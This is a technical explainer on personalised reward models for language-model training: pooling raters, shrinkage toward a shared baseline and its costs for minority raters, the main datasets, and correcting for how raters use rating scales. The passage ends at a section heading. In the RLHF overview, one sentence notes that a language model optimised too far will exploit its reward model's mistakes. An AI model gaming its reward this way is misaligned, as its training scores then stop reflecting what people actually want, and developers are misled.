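# Personalised reward models with a shared baseline, and whose values they encode

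## How a reward model learns from many raters

A reward model gives an AI system's response a numerical score that predicts how much people will prefer it. Developers train a language model by scoring its responses this way and making the high-scoring kinds more likely. Most reward models give a response the same score for everybody, but a personalised reward model can score it differently for different people, favouring brief answers for someone who wants them and long answers for someone else.

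A reward model's raters are the people whose judgements train or test it. One rater seldom supplies enough judgements to fit a whole model, so personalised reward models usually start from a baseline shared by all raters and adjust it for each one. For a rater with little data, the baseline determines most of the score, so it matters where the baseline comes from and whose preferences went into it.

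### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual training of a language model in three stages. Engineers first train the model on good answers that people have written. They then collect people's comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model to get higher reward, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started, because a language model optimised too far will exploit the reward model's mistakes. The second stage uses comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities like tone or politeness, where no single answer is correct.

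A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a choice. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models, in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. PRISM also stores the rating each answer received, but a comparison records only which one the rater preferred. The fitting procedure has to find scores that make choices like this one likely.

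The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.5. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to about 0.73, and a gap of 2 to about 0.88. A gap of 1 against A lowers it to 0.27. The formula uses only the gap, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

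A reward model uses the body of a language model to turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers called a representation, which has 4,096 entries in many mid-sized models. A final layer, the reward head, multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of representations, and a response scores higher the further it lies along that direction. If engineers freeze the body and fit only the head, the task reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the representations of the two responses being compared.

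Researchers test the model on comparisons kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and a model normally can't reach 1.0 because raters sometimes choose against their own scores. If a rater's true scores for the two responses always differ by about 1, the rater chooses the lower-scored response in 27% of cases, so a model with exactly the right scores would reach only 0.73.

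The measure also depends on clean data. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) examined the public code for *LoRe*, a personalisation method introduced by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025). The code formatted each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a bracketed list, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59. Bose and colleagues confirmed to them that the fault had affected the accuracies published in *LoRe*, which are therefore poor evidence for the method.

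### What pooling does to disagreement

A pooled reward model is one model fitted to all raters' judgements with no record of who made them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that, when nothing restricts the scores such a model can assign, its predicted probability for any pair of responses in the training data converges to the vote share. If seven raters out of ten preferred A, the model gives A a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85, and it makes the same prediction for each of the ten raters.

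When raters have opposite preferences, the pooled vote share matches none of them. Suppose one rater scores iced coffee at 2, lukewarm coffee at 0 and hot coffee at −2, and another holds the reverse scores. Between iced and lukewarm, the first picks iced with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12. If each rater contributes the same number of comparisons, the average is 0.5. The other two pairs also average 0.5, so the best-fitting pooled scores are equal for all three drinks. The pooled model therefore predicts each rater's choices no better than chance, even though both have a strong preference on every pair.

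The coffee example comes from *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), which simulates two raters over a continuous range of temperatures. Over wide regions the raters held strong but opposite preferences, so their pooled choices favoured each option with a probability near 0.5. A reward model built for a single rater could not reproduce this pattern, and a generator tuned on the pooled comparisons produced lukewarm coffee for both raters.

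Dumoulin and colleagues then repeated the exercise with language models, using one simulated rater who favoured short sentences and another who favoured long ones. The tuned model wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either rater's own model did. In a control condition, where a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, the tuned model produced both. The problem therefore came from treating two people's choices as one person's, not from the variety of taste. They had separated the coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences, which is a good reason to store a rater identifier with every comparison.

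In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while alternating in proportion to the votes disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows who is asking can pick the better answer for each person, and they show that this never does worse on average. For the two coffee drinkers choosing between iced and lukewarm, knowing who is asking raises the chance of serving the preferred cup from 0.5 to 0.88.

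Pooling raters can still be reasonable in some cases. In the same analysis, if all raters share one preference, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and may need more data to reach the same error. Li and colleagues also accept that assuming a uniform preference may be reasonable for factuality and safety. The case for personalising depends on how much raters disagree and whether their comparisons reveal it.

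### Why a rater's own comparisons are not enough

At the other extreme, one could fit a separate reward model to each rater. But if the reward head has 4,096 weights and a rater has made only five comparisons, many settings of the weights will rank all five correctly and disagree about a sixth. The Bradley-Terry formula also pushes the model towards total confidence. Once a setting ranks all five correctly, doubling every weight doubles the reward gaps and makes the observed choices more probable, so the fit keeps improving as the weights grow.

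Noise can hide a rater's taste when there are only a few comparisons, even if there is only one thing to learn. Suppose we want to learn only whether a rater likes shorter answers, and the true reward gap in favour of the shorter one is always 1. In five comparisons, the longer answer will win at least three times in about one case in eight, and the fit will get the rater's taste backwards. With fifty comparisons, that happens less than once in a thousand cases. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with one another 72% of the time. Their disagreements reflect both carelessness and real differences in taste, and a handful of comparisons is not enough to separate the two.

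Barreto and colleagues tested personalised reward models on simulated raters, each defined by its likes and dislikes among 13 measurable features of a text. They gave each model ten comparisons from a new rater and tested how well it predicted the rest. Models that had to refit a small neural network for each new rater did poorly. The researchers thought this was probably because the networks had too many parameters for ten examples. A model with only 32 personal weights, applied to features learned from all the training raters, predicted about 70% of choices correctly. The simulated raters followed their preferences without error, so real people's choices should be harder to predict.

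Eldagla and colleagues fitted only a small personal adjustment to a shared reward model for raters who were not in its training data. The raters came from Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons from five countries. With five comparisons per person, the adjusted model's held-out accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than the unadjusted shared model's.

Sound data collection can worsen the shortage of data on each rater. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how far a model's training error can differ from its true error across a population. More comparisons from the same raters shrink one part of the bound, but only more raters can shrink the part that comes from variation between raters. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest at one comparison per rater. A team that collected data this way would cover the population well but learn very little about any one rater.

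### A shared baseline and a personal departure

The compromise is to write each rater's reward as a sum:

reward for rater u = shared baseline + personal departure of u.

Li and colleagues use this form inside a language model. Each known rater has a learned vector made of a common part and an individual offset, and a new rater gets only the common part. Eldagla and colleagues split a rater's weights in the same way and add a penalty that grows with the size of the offset. The penalty pulls each rater toward the baseline, an effect statisticians call shrinkage, so a rater with few comparisons stays close to it while one with many consistent comparisons can move away.

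Three different things can serve as the baseline. The simplest is a pretrained reward head, the final layer of a reward model trained earlier on other data. Bose and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both start from a public reward model called Skywork, and LoRe's released code includes an optional penalty meant to pull its shared reward directions toward the Skywork head. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code had loaded a different set of internal weights by mistake, and corrected this for their own comparison. The raters in the new dataset do not influence a pretrained head, which reflects whatever preferences its original training data contained.

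A second kind of baseline is an average fitted to the raters. Eldagla and colleagues estimate a single population direction from all the raters' comparisons together, and each rater influences it in proportion to how many comparisons they supplied. This direction can differ considerably from the pretrained head. On PRISM, the two directions were almost at right angles, although their scores were still correlated. The population direction ranked 63% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 59% for the head.

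The third kind is a prior over raters, a probability distribution that specifies which reward functions are common and which are rare before a given rater has judged anything. Unlike a head or a fitted average, which is a single reward function, a prior has a spread as well as a centre. It can therefore encode that raters vary a lot in how long they like answers to be but very little in whether they want them to be true. A new comparison from a rater then shifts the estimate of that rater's preferences a lot on length and very little on truth. The prior may come from the modeller's assumptions or from data on earlier raters.

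The choice of arrangement determines what the reward model predicts for someone who has rated nothing. The first arrangement uses an older model's scores, the second uses the average of the people in the dataset, and the third averages its prediction over all the raters the prior allows for.

### Four datasets

Research on personalised reward models leans heavily on four datasets, which differ in who did the rating and in how much each rater contributed.

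For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. They asked each participant to hold six conversations with language models on subjects the participant chose: two on anything, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a pool of 21 replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies per turn. The researchers deliberately sought disagreement in the 8,011 conversations they collected, though the sample still leans white, Western and educated. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two participants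 hardly ever judged the same pair of responses.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators picked the best of four responses. Zhang and colleagues had found that four responses sampled in the ordinary way express similar values, which leaves a rater no way to reveal a different preference. For the first turn, they therefore prompted a model to write three responses that differed in values, and added one default response. At least ten annotators judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset directly shows how people disagree about the same material. Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey, separate from the dataset,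 of 15,000 people in the same countries.

Reddit TL;DR is older and was not built for personalisation. It contains the summary comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Each comparison includes a Reddit post, two summaries, a worker's choice between them and that worker's identity. Researchers later used those identities to treat workers as separate raters. The workers are few and prolific. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes an experiment on the five most active, each of whom supplied at least 5,373 training comparisons.

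*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated users instead of human raters. The paper collected eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts from leading language models of the time, then scored every response with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, and that user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores. One setting controls how much the users differ. When it is low, each user nearly copies one of the ten reward models, and as it rises, users blend all ten and become more alike.

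Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users closely resemble people. The ten reward models are mostly products of pooled training, which, as Barreto and colleagues point out, has probably already removed much individual variety. The users are also built as weighted mixtures of a few fixed reward functions, which is exactly what several personalisation methods assume about people, so success on PersonalLLM shows only that such a method works when its assumption holds.

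The amount of data per rater also depends on how experimenters prepare it. Zhang and colleagues count each rated turn as one comparison, but a turn with four ranked responses yields up to six pairs, and a turn where the rater only picks the best of four yields three.

| Dataset | Raters | Data per rater | As prepared for one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | median of 19 rated turns | about 4 training examples per rater (Bose and colleagues) |
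| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | median of 67 rated turns | 200 English-language raters, median of 225 pairs (Eldagla and colleagues) |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 workers with at least 50 judgements | about 4,000 pairs on average | 100 or 150 training pairs per worker (Bose and colleagues) |
| PersonalLLM | simulated; any number | as many as the experimenter wants | 45 prompts per training user, 9 per new user (Bose and colleagues) |

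Experimenters also divide the raters into "seen" and "unseen" groups. They train the shared part of the model on some of the seen raters' comparisons and test the model on others. For each unseen rater, they fit only a personal part, using a few of that rater's comparisons, and test how well the model predicts the rest. The test on unseen raters is closer to what a new user of a deployed system would experience. On Reddit TL;DR, Bose and colleagues put 20 workers in each group and gave the model 50 comparisons from each unseen worker, more than twice what the median PRISM participant provided in total.

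## How pulling each rater toward a shared estimate works

A reward head has thousands of weights, but we can explain shrinkage with one. Suppose responses differ only in brevity, and let θ be the amount that one more unit of brevity adds to a rater's reward. θ is negative for a rater who dislikes short answers. Fitting only that rater's comparisons gives an estimate x of θ, which is noisy but right on average. Averaging over all raters gives a shared value μ. Shrinkage puts the rater's final estimate between x and μ.

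### The squared penalty and the assumption behind it

The usual way to do this is to add a penalty to the fit. If V is the variance of the noise in x, the final estimate is the θ that minimises

(θ − x)² / (2V) + λ(θ − μ)².

The first term is the rater's own loss, which rises as θ moves away from x, the value that best explains the rater's choices. The second term penalises distance from the shared value μ, with strength set by λ. At the minimum, a small change in θ raises one term as much as it lowers the other, so (θ − x)/V + 2λ(θ − μ) = 0. Solving for θ gives a weighted average in which x has weight 1/V and μ has weight 2λ.

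The same formula follows from an assumption about people, with no penalty in sight. Suppose raters' tastes follow a normal distribution around μ with variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a taste θ, once we know x, is proportional to the probability of x under that taste times the share of raters who hold it. Taking minus the logarithm turns this product into a sum, (θ − x)²/(2V) + (θ − μ)²/(2τ²), plus a constant. That is the penalised loss again, with λ = 1/(2τ²). A squared penalty therefore amounts to assuming that raters form a bell curve around the baseline, and its strength amounts to assuming how wide the curve is. With 1/(2τ²) in place of λ, the estimate becomes

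estimate = w × own + (1 − w) × shared, where w = τ² / (τ² + V).

The weight w compares the variance of real differences between raters with the variance of the noise in one rater's estimate. If the two variances are equal, the final estimate is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the shared one. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses this formula to correct for differences in how raters use a rating scale. Raj traces it to Charles Henderson's 1975 work on mixed models and Carl Morris's 1983 work on empirical Bayes methods, which estimate a prior from the data.

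For pairwise choices the rater's loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model and isn't an exact parabola, so the formula is an approximation. V then depends on how much information each comparison provides. Liu and colleagues give this as p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two responses on the feature, where p is the probability that the rater chooses the first. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when the rater is indifferent, and close to zero when the rater is almost certain to choose one response. So n comparisons between responses one unit apart provide at most n/4 of information, and V is at least about 4/n.

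The penalty also stops a rater's weights from growing without limit when the rater has made only a few choices and they all agree. The penalty keeps rising with distance from the baseline, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss can't fall below zero.

### Choosing the strength

With no penalty, w is 1 and each rater keeps their own noisy estimate, while an infinite penalty makes w 0 and gives every rater the shared value. In between, a single λ pulls hardest on the raters with the fewest comparisons, because their V is largest. This happens only if the loss is a sum over the rater's comparisons. Some software averages the loss instead, which gives four comparisons the same total weight as four hundred, and the engineer then has to make the penalty smaller for raters with more data.

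One way to choose λ is to estimate τ² directly. Raters' own estimates vary because their tastes differ and because of noise, so the variance of those estimates is τ² plus the average V. Subtracting the average V from that variance gives an estimate of τ². Raj does this and replaces a negative result with zero, which gives every rater the shared value.

The other common way is to try several penalty strengths and keep the one that best predicts comparisons held out of training. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a range of strengths for a model that predicts which of two generated images a person will prefer. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of 50 visual scores, and each weight is a fitted population average plus a personal adjustment with a squared penalty. Across 631 people, held-out accuracy peaked at about 77.3% at a strength of 0.03 and fell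 to about 74.7% at 1. Using the same weights for everyone, which is roughly what an infinite penalty would give, reached about 69.5%.

In their formula, a strength of 0.03 corresponds to a variance of about 17 between people on each weight, and a strength of 1 to a variance of 0.5. The best setting therefore let people's weights differ widely from the average. But the people in the experiment were the heaviest users of the site that collected the choices, and 390 of them had more than 60 training pairs each. People with that much data need little help from a shared estimate, so the experiment is weaker evidence about raters who have made only a few comparisons.

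In both methods, λ is chosen to work best across all raters combined. An example with two groups shows how this can affect the smaller one.

### Nine raters who like brevity and one who does not

Suppose 90% of raters have a taste of +1.25 for brevity and 10% have a taste of −1.25. Let the shared baseline be the population mean, 1.0. The majority are 0.25 above it and the minority 2.25 below, so τ² = 0.9 × 0.25² + 0.1 × 2.25² = 0.5625. Let V = 4/n, the best case above.

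After four comparisons V is 1 and w is 0.5625/1.5625 = 0.36. Take a minority rater whose own estimate happens to be exactly right. The model gives this rater a taste of

0.36 × (−1.25) + 0.64 × 1.0 = +0.19.

The estimate has the wrong sign, so the model will favour short answers for a rater whose comparisons suggested they dislike brevity. After five comparisons, the estimate is still positive, at +0.07. After six, it is −0.03, which has the right sign but is close to indifference for someone with a strong preference.

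If we add normally distributed noise back in, a rater's own estimate after four comparisons has the wrong sign about 11% of the time in either group. Shrinkage cuts this to about 0.1% for the majority but raises it to 70% for the minority. Across all raters, the rate falls from 11% to 7%, but nearly all the remaining wrong signs belong to the minority. With shrinkage, the minority's rate is still 47% after six comparisons and drops to about 2% after twenty.

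The normal approximation is rough with so few comparisons, but the exact Bradley-Terry loss gives similar results. The penalised estimate is −0.08 if a rater picks the longer answer in all four comparisons and +0.28 if they pick it in three. A minority rater, whose true taste is −1.25, picks the longer answer 78% of the time, so only 37% of minority raters would pick it all four times. The other 63% would end up with a positive estimate.

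V = 4/n is also a low estimate of the noise, because it assumes the rater is nearly indifferent between the options in each comparison. For a rater with a taste of 1.25 in either direction, V is closer to 5.8/n. At that noise level, a minority rater whose own estimate is exactly right needs nine comparisons for the pulled estimate to have the correct sign.

The table uses V = 4/n. The second column of estimates is for a minority rater whose own estimate is exactly right. The errors are average squared distances from the true taste.

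| Comparisons | w | Minority rater's shrunk estimate | Error of own estimate, any rater | Error after shrinkage, all raters | Error after shrinkage, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | +0.19 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 2.20 |
| 6 | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 0.74 | −0.66 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.88 | −0.97 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With four comparisons, shrinkage cuts the average error by almost two-thirds but more than doubles the minority's error. An engineer who looked only at the average would miss that increase.

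### Which raters the pull helps

Shrinkage moves a rater's estimate a fraction 1 − w of the way to the mean. If the rater's true taste is a distance d from the mean, this creates a systematic error of (1 − w)d. Shrinkage also reduces the variance of the estimate from V to w²V. The expected squared error is therefore (1 − w)²d² + w²V, compared with V for the rater's own estimate.

Shrinkage helps the rater if the first quantity is smaller, which means (1 − w)²d² < (1 − w²)V. Dividing both sides by (1 − w)² gives d² < V(1 + w)/(1 − w), and putting in the formula for w turns this into

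d² < 2τ² + V.

At four comparisons, the limit on the right-hand side is 2.125. The majority's squared distance is 0.06 and the minority's is 5.06, so the majority gain and the minority lose. With a single comparison the limit is 5.125, and even the minority gain very slightly, because one comparison gives almost no information. They lose from the second comparison onward. More data make the loss smaller but never turn it into a gain, since the limit falls toward 2τ² = 1.125 as the noise disappears.

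If tastes followed a bell curve, at least 84% of raters would fall inside the limit whatever the noise. If raters instead form two groups a distance D apart, with a share p in the smaller one, the pull makes estimates for the minority less accurate on average whenever (1 − p)(1 − 3p)D² exceeds V. This can't happen when p is a third or more, because the left-hand side is then zero or negative. A group that large moves the mean toward itself and increases τ², so its members are pulled less strongly and toward a closer point than members of a small group would be.

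Pulling estimates toward a shared mean can reduce average error even when the true values don't follow a bell curve. In *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, Duan and Wang (2022) show that a squared penalty of a particular strength reproduces the James-Stein estimator of 1961. For four or more quantities measured with equal normal noise, shrinking the measurements toward their mean in this way gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. This guarantee covers only the total, and Duan and Wang point out that the estimator can do much worse than the raw measurements for individuals far from the rest. Raj recommends a separate audit of minority raters where unusual views matter to a decision.

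Two penalty strengths with almost the same average error can also treat minority raters very differently. In the two-group example, doubling the assumed τ² to 1.125 halves the penalty. At four comparisons, this raises w to 0.53 and the average error only from 0.36 to 0.40, but the minority's error falls from 2.20 to 1.40. A minority rater whose own estimate is exactly right now gets a combined estimate of −0.19, which has the correct sign. The average error barely changes because the original w minimised it, and the curve is flat around that minimum, while the minority's error curve is steep there.

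Where the baseline sits matters as much as the strength of the pull. Suppose the baseline is a pretrained reward head that is neutral about brevity, with a taste of 0, instead of the population average. Every rater is then 1.25 away from it, so τ², now the spread around the head, is 1.5625, and the best w at four comparisons is 0.61. Compared with shrinkage toward the average, the majority's error rises from 0.16 to 0.61 and the minority's falls from 2.20 to 0.61. The average error across all raters is higher with the neutral head.

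### Leaving most raters exactly at the centre

A squared penalty has zero slope at the baseline, so even weak evidence moves a rater's estimate slightly away from it. The slope grows with distance, so the penalty pulls hardest on the most unusual raters. A penalty on the plain distance, λ|θ − μ|, has a sharp corner at the baseline and a slope of constant size λ on either side. The estimate therefore stays at the baseline unless the rater's data pull harder than λ, and once it moves away, the penalty pulls equally hard at any distance.

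Duan and Wang work out the case where each rater has one noisy estimate. The penalty puts a rater whose own estimate lies within a distance λ of the centre exactly at the centre, and moves everyone else toward it by exactly λ. The centre is a robust average, which limits the influence of distant raters, whereas under the squared penalty it is the ordinary mean.

In the two-group example at four comparisons, with λ = 1 (one standard error of a rater's own estimate), the centre settles near 1.1. If a minority rater's own estimate is exactly right, the method moves it from −1.25 to −0.25, which keeps the correct sign. With noise included, 40% of minority raters get the wrong sign, compared with 70% under the squared penalty, and their average squared error falls from 2.20 to about 1.77. The average over all raters also falls, from 0.36 to about 0.33. The method suits this population because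 most raters are close together and a few are far away. If tastes followed a bell curve, the squared penalty would do better on average.

The limit on the pull is only useful if λ is small. Duan and Wang prove that their method is never much worse than separate estimates, up to constant and logarithmic factors, but their theorem uses a conservatively large λ. For a thousand raters it is about 25 standard errors, which would leave almost every rater at the shared estimate. In practice λ needs tuning, and choosing it by cross-validation on average accuracy brings back the problem that a small group hardly affects the average.

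For models with many weights, Duan and Wang's guarantee requires each rater's data to carry information about every direction in weight space, and twenty comparisons can't do that for a reward head with 4,096 weights. Kim (2026), in *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds*, removes this requirement by penalising the difference between the predictions of two sets of weights on the rater's own data, rather than the distance between the weights themselves. Directions that the rater's data has no information about then don't add to the penalty. Kim proves that the resulting prediction error is of no worse order than that of fitting each rater alone, even if the raters have nothing in common. This guarantee is weak for a rater with few comparisons, because a model fitted to that rater alone predicts badly.

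### Mixed-effects HodgeRank

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, were early to apply a penalty of this kind to pairwise preferences. HodgeRank finds one score per item that best fits everybody's comparisons. They added two personal terms, so that annotator u's preference for item i over item j is

The model treats rater u's preference for i over j as u's score for i minus u's score for j, plus u's position bias and noise. Each of u's scores is the common score for that item plus u's departure from it.

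Position bias is a habit of clicking the left or right option regardless of what it shows. The penalty applies to the overall size of an annotator's departures from the common ranking, not to each one separately. An annotator therefore either follows the common ranking on every item or has their own ranking.

The algorithm produces a series of models. It starts with every annotator at the common ranking, then lets annotators depart from it one after another, beginning with those who have large departures and many comparisons. If it runs to the end, everyone has a separate ranking and the model overfits, so cross-validation is used to choose a stopping point, which serves the same purpose as the penalty strength.

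In a simulation with 500 annotators and 30 items, 40% of the annotators had personal tastes and, independently, 40% had a position bias, a tendency to favour one button. The mixed-effects model had an average squared test error of 0.095, against 0.130 for the common ranking. Random noise in the simulated answers accounts for 0.09 of each figure, so the mixed-effects model removed almost nine-tenths of the common ranking's avoidable error. Position bias contributed about 0.016 of the common ranking's error and personal taste about 0.024, so some of the gain came from modelling position bias rather than taste. The conditions were also favourable, since each annotator made between 100 and 500 comparisons and the data followed the model's own assumptions.

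*From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) brought the method closer to a modern reward model. It describes each item by a list of features and gives each person a weight on every feature, made up of a common part and a personal departure from it. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so a person can depart from the majority on one feature and follow it on the rest. The paper also adds a Bradley-Terry version. In a simulation with 100 users, every test comparison included at least one item that was absent from training. The common ranking got 31% of these comparisons wrong, and the Bradley-Terry version with personal weights got 18% wrong. The users differed a great deal because the simulation drew their departures from the same distribution as the common weights.

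The results from real annotators were harder to interpret. In the 2016 experiments, 340 people made 8,823 choices between colleges they might attend, about 26 each. At the best stopping point, the model had moved only seven of them away from the common ranking. Xu and colleagues explain that others also had fairly large departures but had made too few comparisons to establish them with confidence. A rater who stays at the common ranking may therefore agree with it or may not have rated enough, and the fitted model does not distinguish between the two.

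The annotators whom the model allows to differ from the shared estimate don't always have unusual tastes. When people compared the quality of distorted versions of one picture, nine of the first ten annotators the model allowed to differ had clicked the same side every time. The researchers checked the website and found that it selected the left option by default.

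## Correcting for how each rater uses the rating scale

A reward model can learn an annotator's habit, such as clicking the left option by default, as if it were a preference. People also have habits when they use rating scales. In *Response Style Characterization for Repeated Measures Using the Visual Analogue Scale*, Minusa, Matsumura and colleagues (2024) describe people who keep to the top of a slider whatever the question, and others who keep to the bottom, the middle or the two ends. Two raters can therefore agree on which responses are better and still give them very different numbers.

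PRISM's raters used a slider of this kind. Kirk and colleagues chose it partly because it records how strongly someone prefers a response, but they accept that such ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings. The dataset's 68,371 ratings average 65.1 on the hundred-point scale, with a standard deviation of 29.3.

Raj proposes a method, PEBS, for predicting these ratings. It leaves a shared reward model unchanged and learns, for each rater, how to convert that model's score into the rating they would give.

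### A line for each rater

The conversion is a straight line:

rating = slope × score + offset.

The offset is the rating a person gives a response that the model scores at zero, and the slope is the number of points they add for each extra unit of score. One rater might have a slope of 5 and an offset of 70, and another a slope of 20 and an offset of 40. Both would give 80 to a response with a score of 2, but for a response with a score of 0, the first would give 70 and the second 40.

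Raj first trains the shared model, a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5, on pooled PRISM comparisons. It ranks 64% of pairs correctly for raters outside its training data. The algorithm then fits a least-squares line for each rater with at least six ratings, which includes 1,394 of the 1,396 raters.

These personal lines are noisy. The variance of an estimated slope is σ²/(n × the variance of the model's scores), where n is the number of ratings the rater gave and σ is the typical distance of a rating from the line. If the model gave similar scores to everything a rater saw, the slope stays uncertain even after many ratings.

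The algorithm then pulls each slope toward a population slope, using the variance estimate and the weight w from the previous section, and does the same for the offsets. It can handle slopes and offsets separately because they are almost uncorrelated across raters (correlation 0.09). In a simulation with 1,394 raters, using an estimate of the real variation instead of its true value increased the expected squared error by only about 0.2%.

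The fitted PRISM values show how strong the pull is. The variance of offsets between raters is 115.7 (a standard deviation of about 11 points), and σ is 23.5. If we measure scores from each rater's own average, as the implementation does, the noise variance of an offset is σ²/n. For six ratings that is 92, so w is 115.7/(115.7 + 92) = 0.56. A rater whose six ratings average 15 points above the shared prediction gets an adjustment of about 8 points. With 49 ratings, the PRISM average, w is 0.91 and the adjustment is almost 14 points.

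### Results on PRISM

Raj fitted the lines on four-fifths of each rater's ratings, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every rating had been predicted once. The error is the root mean squared error, in points on the slider.

| Conversion from score to rating | Held-out error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | |
| A personal line, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
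| A personal line with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each rater their own line. Shrinkage reduces the error by a further 0.4 points, and the gain is fairly consistent, with lower error than lines without shrinkage for 77.3% of raters. The resulting error of 23.33 is still large for ratings whose standard deviation is 29.3.

Most of the improvement comes from the personal offsets, which reduce the error by 7.46% on their own, compared with 0.74% for personal slopes alone. The gain from the offsets remains even when the reward model's scores are shuffled so that they carry no information about the responses. PEBS therefore mostly learns whether someone tends to give high or low ratings, and only the small gain from the slopes depends on the reward model.

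The 8.58% also somewhat overstates the gain. A random split can put three replies to a prompt in the training data and the fourth in the test data, so the model may have already learned how the rater felt about that conversation. When the test used each rater's most recent fifth of ratings, the gain was 7.55%. When it held out whole conversations, the gain was 5.88%, of which 4.70% came from offsets alone. I think 5.88% is the best estimate of the gain on a new conversation. A rival method that groups similar raters gained 8.13% in the same test.

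### Harm ratings, and where the method fails

PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so somebody's low ratings may reflect bad answers from the models rather than how that person uses the scale. The replication on harm ratings avoids this problem. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help trafficking children as an example of 100. PEBS still reduced the error by 9.66%, so raters differ even when they see the same prompts and examples.

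In this replication, using personal offsets alone or personal slopes alone gave worse predictions on PluriHarms than the shared line did. This is puzzling because Raj's formula for forecasting the gain adds a positive contribution from each, so either should help by itself.

Even when everyone rates the same prompts, an offset is ambiguous. Someone who rates every prompt 15 points higher than average may just push the slider further, or may believe that more requests are harmful. Survey researchers sometimes ask everybody to rate the same short invented cases, called anchoring vignettes, and treat differences in those ratings as differences in scale use. As Minusa and colleagues note, this works only if people understand the cases in the same way, which is doubtful when the subject is harm.

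PEBS had almost no effect on MultiPref, where people state preferences on a five-point scale. The forecasting formula came within 0.2 percentage points of the observed gain on both PRISM and PluriHarms, but on MultiPref it predicted a gain of 17.96% and the actual gain was 0.47%. PEBS assumes normally distributed variation around a line, which doesn't fit a few ordered categories, because the step from "slightly better" to "much better" need not be the same size as the step before it.

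Psychometrics has an older tool for such data, the Rasch model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a version of it to ratings of hate speech. The model gives each rater a severity and each step between neighbouring categories its own threshold, and it places comments, questions and raters on one continuous scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use the same family of models to separate the quality of AI output from raters' severity and their tendency to choose ratings near the middle of the scale.

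The worst failures came from HelpSteer2, a dataset that does not identify its raters. Raj treated its five scoring attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters and trained reward models to predict coherence. The error on coherence fell by 42% with Phi-3, but rose by 171% and 110% with two models of the Llama family, Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. Both had given nearly the same score to every response, which makes a slope very hard to estimate, although Raj treats the near-constant scores as a symptom and not a proven cause. When the same two models were trained to predict verbosity instead, the error on coherence fell by about 43%.

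These failures are more informative about fragile reward models than about raters, because scoring attributes are not people. On PRISM and PluriHarms, all three reward models tested improved, including one from the Llama family.

### Why the ranking stays the same

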